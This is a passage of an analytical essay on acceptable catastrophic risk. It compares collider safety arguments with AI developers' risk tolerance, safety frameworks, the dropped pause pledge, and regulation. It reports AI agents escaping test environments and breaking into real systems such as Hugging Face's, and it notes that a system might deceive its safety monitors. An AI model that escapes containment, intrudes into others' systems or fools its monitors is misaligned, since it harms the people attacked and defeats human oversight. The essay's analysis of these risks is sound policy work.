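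| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, revised, strongest bound | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

In their first version, Busza and colleagues said that even the 1 in 10,000 bound left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues called their own main bound safe and stringent. Kent notes that a 1 in 50 million risk is comparable to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, but that risk of killing everyone has an expected toll of 120 deaths. He asked how many deaths people would accept if the experiment were certain to kill someone. He guessed fewer than about ten, and thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was sure to kill 120. He concluded that the 1 in 50 million risk was unacceptable too, because for a society that dislikes large losses, a chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a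 certain loss with the same expected toll.

De Rujula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. This multiplication is standard in risk analysis, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to decide when a small chance of killing everyone is too large. Dar and colleagues also claimed their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At the yearly risk their bound allowed, 1 in 500 million, the total risk over that period would be about 63%.

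None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The survival of the Moon and stars rules out a high risk, but it is also consistent with no risk, which current theory implies. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of the case, also stresses that flaws in the safety papers don't make a disaster likely. Kent objected to how the bounds were used to reassure people. He argued that if the bounds alone were supposed to justify the experiment, people should have been willing to run it even if the risk were as high as the bounds allowed.

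After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions, said they were not deciding what risk was acceptable, and based their argument on theory. As Kent understands it, the US government had already authorised the experiment by then, based partly on the first version. He did not know of Brookhaven seeking fresh authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. The public heard far more about RHIC than it had about Trinity, but much of that information came from the original version, which had since been revised.

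Kent wanted general agreement on an acceptable level of risk well before any risky experiment, and thought that policy should follow the majority's view. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debates. At Brookhaven, physicists chosen by the laboratory effectively set the limit. Their expertise in physics didn't qualify them to decide how much danger six billion people should accept. AI developers face the same problem when they judge the risks of their own systems.

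Defenders of the experiment might object that Kent ignored its benefits. He conceded that his limit of 1 in 10^15 a year might be too strict, because basic physics could someday lead to discoveries that save many lives. But in that case supporters should have argued that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. Defenders might also object that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent thought that physicists could have lowered the bounds on the risk substantially with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments.

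Another argument is that a new risk is acceptable if it is much smaller than the natural risks people already live with. This would support running RHIC if it were the only such experiment, but a thousand small added risks could together exceed the natural risk. The argument wouldn't support AI developers, because an extinction risk of 1.05% a year would be about a million times the annual chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid strike.

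### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a very low bound on a risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. In 2000, Kent wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that a one-in-a-million chance of error was "alarmingly high" when the error could kill everyone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed this concern as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

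Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound, P(*X* | *A*). The full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

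A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

Mistakes can enter at any stage of a scientific analysis. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats its interior. In 1954 Los Alamos predicted that its Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a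 Japanese fisherman. The same laboratory had earlier ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That argument had a much larger margin for error, but Castle Bravo shows that experts can make serious mistakes even when the stakes are high.

The argument from stars in the RHIC study took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk that the study reported. One possible gap concerns how long strangelets last. In a passage that *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes, Kent pointed out that if they survived for between a millionth of a second and a million years, those from RHIC could still do harm, but almost none of those from space would last long enough to leave a visible trace.

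After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the safety argument its defenders had relied on. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because people can only look back from a planet that has survived. Even if most planets like the Earth had perished, observers on the remaining ones would see much the same history. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the yearly risk from colliders was below one in a trillion.

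CERN did better with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its more powerful machine near Geneva. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If a black hole could be both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime, or black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

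Backup arguments like these help a great deal if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. In practice, they often share assumptions. Kent pointed out that the RHIC bounds from the Moon and stars, for example, still relied on theories of how strangelets behave.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that black holes posed no risk "of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is far greater, so the figure conveys little beyond his confidence.

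Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to keep expected deaths below 1,000, a limit they chose only as an illustration. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of it killing everyone would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for further analysis by both physicists and people from outside physics. They expected CERN to go ahead without it.

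For moderate risks, a mistake in the report could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but a figure of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that it was wrong and that people should accept the report's figure, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, 100 times the reported one.

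The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster given a flaw, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. In their example, they assume it is one in a thousand. If the chance of disaster given a flawed report about a collider were only one in a billion, because strangelets probably don't exist, the total risk would stay at about one in a billion. The formula gives a good reason to distrust very small numbers, but it doesn't show that colliders are dangerous.

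The possibility of a flawed safety argument is more troubling for AI, because many researchers consider disaster fairly likely to begin with. Suppose a company claims that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and outsiders think there is a 5% chance that the company's argument is flawed. If the risk would be 10% with a flawed argument, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times what the company claims. To reduce the overall risk to 1 in 10,000, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 0.1%. That is the low end of the range estimated for biomedical papers, whose researchers have far more practice at finding mistakes in their field.

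## What AI developers say they accept and what they do

Arthur Compton, if Pearl Buck quoted him correctly, named the risk at which he would have stopped the atomic bomb project. The heads of AI companies have often said how likely they think a disaster is, but they have said much less about the probability at which they would stop. Outsiders have to infer their risk tolerance from the reasons they give, the policies they publish and the times they have slowed down.

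### Why leaders say they go on

In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an unusually full account of why someone who fears AI would build it. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could be done safely.

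He also rejects the comparison with rolling dice, in which AI has a fixed chance of ending in disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but some remains whatever precautions a company takes, and the company has to justify that remaining risk when it decides to go ahead. A "very small" risk could mean one in a million or 1%.

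In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months earlier, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

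Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has become more optimistic in public. In 2015, while he was co-founding the company, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication. OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic in November 2025, in a statement quoted by the Future of Life Institute. It added that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it. That standard doesn't cover training or testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

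Other leaders give different reasons. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrote that the mere possibility of a large rise in human wealth and well-being "demands that we pursue it". Google's current chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the biggest risk could be missing out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worries more about an untrustworthy government or company having very powerful AI than about AI escaping control. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as sentimental. The Obsolete Newsletter's only sources for this are other people's accounts of private conversations.

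These reasons imply different limits on acceptable risk. Someone who builds AI for its benefits should stop when the risk passes the break-even level. Someone who builds it only to keep a worse rival from building it first might accept any risk lower than the risk from the rival's AI. Someone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor might not consider human extinction much of a loss.

Sceptics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. If so, their statements are weak evidence of how much risk they accept. The Obsolete Newsletter replies that if such talk were good for business, more technology executives would do it, but the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia mostly dismissed or ignored the danger. A commenter answered that Altman might still have used fear of extinction to raise money early on, then stopped talking about it once it became inconvenient.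 That could be true of Altman, but it doesn't explain why researchers with no company to promote share the concern.

### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published by then. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they drew their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving phrases such as "we may consider" lower scores than firm promises. One person scored each part, then two others checked the results for consistency.

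Risk analysis and evaluation, one of the four equally weighted parts, covers whether a company states a risk tolerance, turns it into measurable thresholds and promises to halt if it can't meet them.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
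| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Meta scored 22% for stating a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company said what probability of a given severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop. Britain's limit for major industrial sites, by contrast, sets both a number of deaths, 50, and a probability.

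The gap is widest for loss of control, the danger most relevant to extinction and disempowerment. xAI sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only for attacks that misuse its systems. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned AI as exploratory and expressly declines to set criteria for accepting the risk. The median score for precautions against loss of control was 6%.

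The scores measure how clearly a company describes its policy, not how cautious the policy is. A company that openly accepted a 5% yearly risk of extinction could score well on this criterion. Meta came first because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, although its leaders have been among the most dismissive of existential risk. Companies may also be more or less careful than their written policies suggest. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to be cautious about G42's third place.

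Some frameworks tie the acceptable risk to what competitors do. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a system on the grounds that the system adds little to the risk from competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous systems without them. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to act. Every company could meet such a test by pointing to the others, however high the total risk became.

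### A dropped pledge and several pauses

Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. According to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained the change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification.

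The argument may be sound, but a risk tolerance that stops applying whenever a rival is less careful doesn't limit the risk to the public. Amodei later said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but this doesn't replace the pledge either. He gives no probability at which the company would stop, and names nobody outside it who could decide that this point had been reached.

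AI companies have nevertheless paused some of their work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In August, OpenAI also halted training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls, according to Prothom Alo.

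These decisions delayed OpenAI's work, so they are better evidence of a company's attitude than a statement of values. They show that there is some risk OpenAI wouldn't run to save two weeks, but not how much. Suppose its managers put the total risk of catastrophe at 5% and expected better controls to reduce it to 4.9%. Pausing would show that they thought a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point was worth two weeks, and resuming would show that they accepted the remaining 4.9%. An outsider would see the same pause if the figures were 0.05% and 0.049%.

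The pauses also followed incidents. A company that stops after its agents attack a stranger's computers may be worried about extinction, lawsuits, customers or all of them. And pausing after an incident works only if people are still able to respond after the first serious one. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same misaligned behaviour could have been catastrophic.

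### Jacob Coxon's charge

Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was reputed to take safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish news report. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His seven posts had 169 million views within five days.

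According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, which summarises his posts, he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. But people at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the danger well and felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company shouldn't decide on in its internal chat channels. He argued that anyone who wanted to rush AI alignment should first be far more certain that no safer path existed.

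Anthropic did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked for comment. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, the software developer paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared the same week, though in it he attributes the change in his thinking to faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack.

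paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. That is largely true of the danger itself, which makes this a clear case of people with similar views of a risk disagreeing about whether to run it. But they do seem to disagree about one important fact, which is what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Coxon thought agreements between American companies had become more realistic and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible, and proposes instead to slow down and give independent evaluators permanent access to the companies.

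Even if Coxon is wrong about the alternatives, his objection to who decides still stands. Amodei accepts part of it, since he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, but that wouldn't by itself let society refuse the risk of building it.

### Why a company may accept more risk than the public

Nobody has measured how much risk the public would accept, so it is impossible to show directly that AI companies exceed that amount. But there are reasons to expect that they do, even if their leaders are honest and no more reckless than anyone else.

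A company's owners keep much of the gain from a gamble, but they can lose no more than their stake. Suppose the owners have $100 billion invested in a company that is deciding whether to release a new system. If the system works, they gain $50 billion and customers gain another $50 billion. There is a 5% chance that it fails, in which case the company becomes worthless and the public suffers $10 trillion in damage that the company can't pay for.

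| | Owners only | Everyone, including the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the system works | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Loss if it fails | $100 billion | $10.1 trillion |
| Expected result at a 5% risk | Gain of $42.5 billion | Loss of $410 billion |
| Break-even risk | 33% | 1% |

Someone who considered only the owners' returns would accept more than 30 times the risk that makes sense for everyone together. Making the owners liable for more of the damage would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount they could pay.

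Extinction would kill the owners too, so they differ from everyone else mainly in what they stand to gain. Suppose a founder values success, which would bring him wealth and a place in history, at a tenth of the rest of his life, while an ordinary customer values it at only a hundredth of hers. The founder would break even at a risk of about 9% (0.1/1.1), and the customer at about 1%. These figures leave out other people's lives, which a decent founder would count. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, its leaders don't simply maximise the owners' returns, though investors who buy its shares may want them to.

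Founders are selected for optimism, just like the staff who join them. This can happen even if nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose 100 people consider starting an AI company whose true value to the world is zero. Their estimates of its value form a bell curve centred on zero, and only people whose estimate is more than one standard deviation (a measure of the spread) above zero go ahead. About 16 people will start companies, and their estimates will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, even though they estimated as carefully as the other 84.

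The leader of a safety-minded company can be pessimistic about AI in general, but has to believe that his own company makes things better. Amodei and Hubinger both give alarming estimates of the danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. A leader who lost that belief would therefore have to halt the company or leave it. Most of the people still running such companies will be those who still hold that belief, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

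The problem grows when any one of several parties can act without the others' agreement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse". The party with the most optimistic estimate then determines whether a project goes ahead. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each party makes an honest but imperfect estimate and goes ahead if it is above zero. A single party will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With ten parties judging independently, at least one will go ahead about 82% of the time.

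One remedy is for each judge to demand stronger evidence than he would alone. To bring the chance of a mistake back down to 16%, each of the ten would have to proceed only if his estimate was at least 1.1 standard deviations above zero. Another remedy is to decide together. If the project needed the support of six of the ten, it would go ahead by mistake only about 0.2% of the time. But joint decisions can also block good projects. If the true value were one standard deviation above zero, requiring all ten to agree would stop the project 82% of the time.

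AI companies differ somewhat from the judges in the example. They read the same research, hire from one another and watch one another's results, so their errors are probably related. If all ten judges made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall back to 16%. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, which also lowers the chance, but with five independent judges it would still be 58%. And once one company goes ahead, the others may decide that holding back no longer achieves anything.

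### Would others build it anyway?

The developers' main defence is that advanced AI is coming whatever any one company does, so the world is safer if a careful company is among those building it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". On this view, a cautious company that chose not to build advanced AI would make the industry less cautious and leave almost all of the danger in place.

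The strongest form of the defence holds even if the careful company doesn't win. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which other companies copy published safety methods, and good practices attract employees that rivals also want. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models, warn the public and use AI to defend against systems that others build carelessly.

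Some evidence supports him. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access, Altman announced that OpenAI would do so too. But good practices don't seem to spread quickly. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. That gap should be smaller if companies readily copied one another's best commitments. Companies may be doing more than they have committed to in their frameworks, but in several cases the written commitments had become weaker.

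The defence has to assume that a careless company will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful company would lower the risk by competing. Suppose that the careless company's system would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that a careful company would have a 40% chance of finishing first if it entered the race, with a 5% risk if it did. The total risk would then be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 14%. That is six percentage points lower than if the careful company stayed out, or about 500 million fewer expected deaths. If those figures were right, it would be hard to defend staying out just to avoid complicity.

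However, a new competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the careless company cut corners in response and its risk rose to 25%, the total would be 17%. If it rose to 30%, the total would be back at 20%, and the careful company would not have reduced it. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

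The company must also actually be more careful than its rivals. If five companies each put their own risk at 5% and everyone else's at 20%, they can't all be right, because each company's 5% for itself contradicts the 20% the other four give it. Yet each would still conclude that it should take part. Optimists are more inclined to found such companies, which makes this kind of mistake likely.

If every developer justifies building advanced AI by saying that others will build it anyway, that claim becomes true partly because they all believe it. Each company assumes that its rivals will continue regardless of what it does. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies likewise race to build something that each would rather nobody built. A useful test of a company that relies on this defence is therefore whether it would stop if the others did, and whether it works to make that possible.

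By this test, the developers' record is mixed but better than it was. More than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for one in September. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then backed Amodei's proposal. Developers give up little by agreeing in public until one of them has to slow down first, but their agreement makes it harder for any of them to say that the others would never cooperate.

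Governments may be the greater obstacle to a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In January, the blogger thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* had criticised him for ruling out more ambitious action by flatly asserting that others would go ahead regardless.

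How much developers would lose by pausing depends on how far behind the next developer is. Companies that agreed to stop for a year would still be ahead afterward if their closest rival outside the agreement were two years behind, but not if it were two months behind. Estimates of this gap are unreliable. In 2024 Schmidt told Bloomberg that the United States was two or three years ahead of China, and about six months later he said at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are now well ahead of everyone else, including Chinese companies. If so, each company's belief that someone else would soon build the same system is true mainly because of the other, and the two could remove the problem by agreeing to pause together.

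Competition also can't be Amodei's whole justification, because he calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. Even if every rival agreed to stop, he would want to continue more slowly for the benefits. He would then need to show that those benefits justify exposing everyone to the risk of continuing.

### Whether the defence justifies the remaining risk

If all the assumptions hold and the careful company lowers the risk from 20% to 14%, everyone has a better chance of survival than if it had stayed out. On the expected-benefit view, that is enough to justify taking part. Ex ante contractualists might agree, since the company could tell each person that its decision was in that person's interest. This defence is therefore much stronger than pointing to volunteers or a large total benefit.

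It justifies a choice between two bad situations. If a factory that pollutes a river takes over a contract from a dirtier one, the people downstream are better off, but they can still demand to know why anyone is polluting the river. In the AI example, the careful company causes the disaster itself in 2% of cases (0.4 × 5%), which means about 166 million expected deaths. It can excuse these only on the grounds that it prevents more deaths, and only while there is no safer way to do so. The excuse would fail if the company could get the same improvement by publishing its safety research without building the most dangerous systems, or by joining an agreement to wait.

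The defence also sets no upper limit. A company with a 79% risk could use it against a rival with an 80% risk. A developer who relies on it has therefore said only that someone else's risk would be worse, not what risk is acceptable. If competition does prevent developers from being more careful, they have good reason to support a limit that binds both them and their rivals.

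## Who should set the limit and who should pay for the risk

If a limit is to bind every developer, someone has to set it. At present, the law mostly lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. For loss of control and three other dangers, the company has to define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, and explain how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may miss something and its safeguards may fail. If the risk is too high by these criteria, the company has to improve its safeguards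 and assess the risk again before going ahead.

The Code sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. A company may rate a risk "moderate" or "critical" without estimating its probability, so it could comply without revealing whether it would accept a 0.1% or a 5% chance of losing control. It must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, though the Code doesn't require that they do.

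Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but they must obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, gaining access to models and recalling them. The Commission has no numerical limit on risk to apply, so much depends on its officials' judgement and expertise. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

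California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no maximum probability for these incidents, whereas HSE's limit for British industrial sites, which also starts at 50 deaths, is 1 in 5,000 a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. An earlier version of the act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

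The US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Two months later, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting these models. In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to release it. If the framework contains a limit on risk, the people exposed to that risk can't find out what the limit is.

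On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The aim is to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord sets no maximum acceptable probability of failure. It also establishes no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as designed without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

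In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to prohibit AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would also pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Companies would then need government authorisation to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Lawmakers can ban a type of system without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, but the ban works only if officials can recognise that type before someone builds it.

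### Proposals for a number

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of extinction from AI should be no higher than about one in 100 million a year. That is roughly the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, and with 8.3 billion people alive it means 83 expected deaths a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade averages more than 1% a year, over a million times Russell's limit. Yet Russell's limit is lenient compared with HSE's 50-death rule, which would allow only one chance in 830 billion a year if extended to the whole world.

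The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, which he estimates at above 90%. He calls this probability the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, whose reported limit on the risk from the atomic bomb was three in a million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies reached similar answers, governments would become willing to agree on safety rules.

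Tegmark and three colleagues tried to estimate part of this risk in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They modeled oversight as a game between a weaker AI system and a stronger one, and rated each system as chess players are rated. They calculated that an overseer facing an opponent rated 400 points higher would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about spotting malicious code. In chess, the higher-rated player would score about 91% with that advantage. These games are much simpler than supervising a superintelligence, so the results are weak support for a figure as high as 90%. The word "constant" is also misleading, because the probability depends on the precautions people take.

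Even with a Compton constant to estimate how large the danger is, a government would need a limit like Russell's to define how much danger to accept.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should set the limit "through democratically legitimate processes", as they do in other dangerous industries. US aviation authorities, for example, require catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Until regulators set a limit for AI, Campos and colleagues want each developer to state its own, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' standards.

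The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation, would be far too lenient for extinction. An AI system that ran continuously with that chance of killing everyone would cause about 73,000 expected deaths a year. Aviation is still a useful comparison because a public authority sets one limit for every manufacturer.

A regulator would also have to say whether its limit applied to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies shared Russell's limit equally, each could run a risk of only about one in a billion a year.

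### Checking whether a system meets the limit

Nobody can yet verify that an AI system meets a limit like Russell's. If the yearly risk of disaster were *p*, the chance of avoiding one would fall to 5% after about 3/*p* years, so it takes that many years without a disaster to rule out a risk of *p* with 95% confidence. Confirming Russell's limit from such a record would take about 300 million years, and ruling out even a 1% yearly risk would take about 300 years.

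Aviation engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, so they don't have to wait a billion hours to measure it. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI safeguards may not be independent, since a system that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others. Campos and colleagues admit that as of early 2025, no method could give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous capabilities was safe.

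Russell answers that the developer should bear the burden of proof, as in aviation and medicine. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe enough, and regulators don't approve the drug just because nobody knows how to test it. Britain took a similar approach when it banned a carcinogen that nobody could reliably control. This answers the objection well, but for now it would effectively ban any system that might plausibly cause extinction. A limit of one in a million would have the same effect as one in 100 million, because no developer could prove that it met either.

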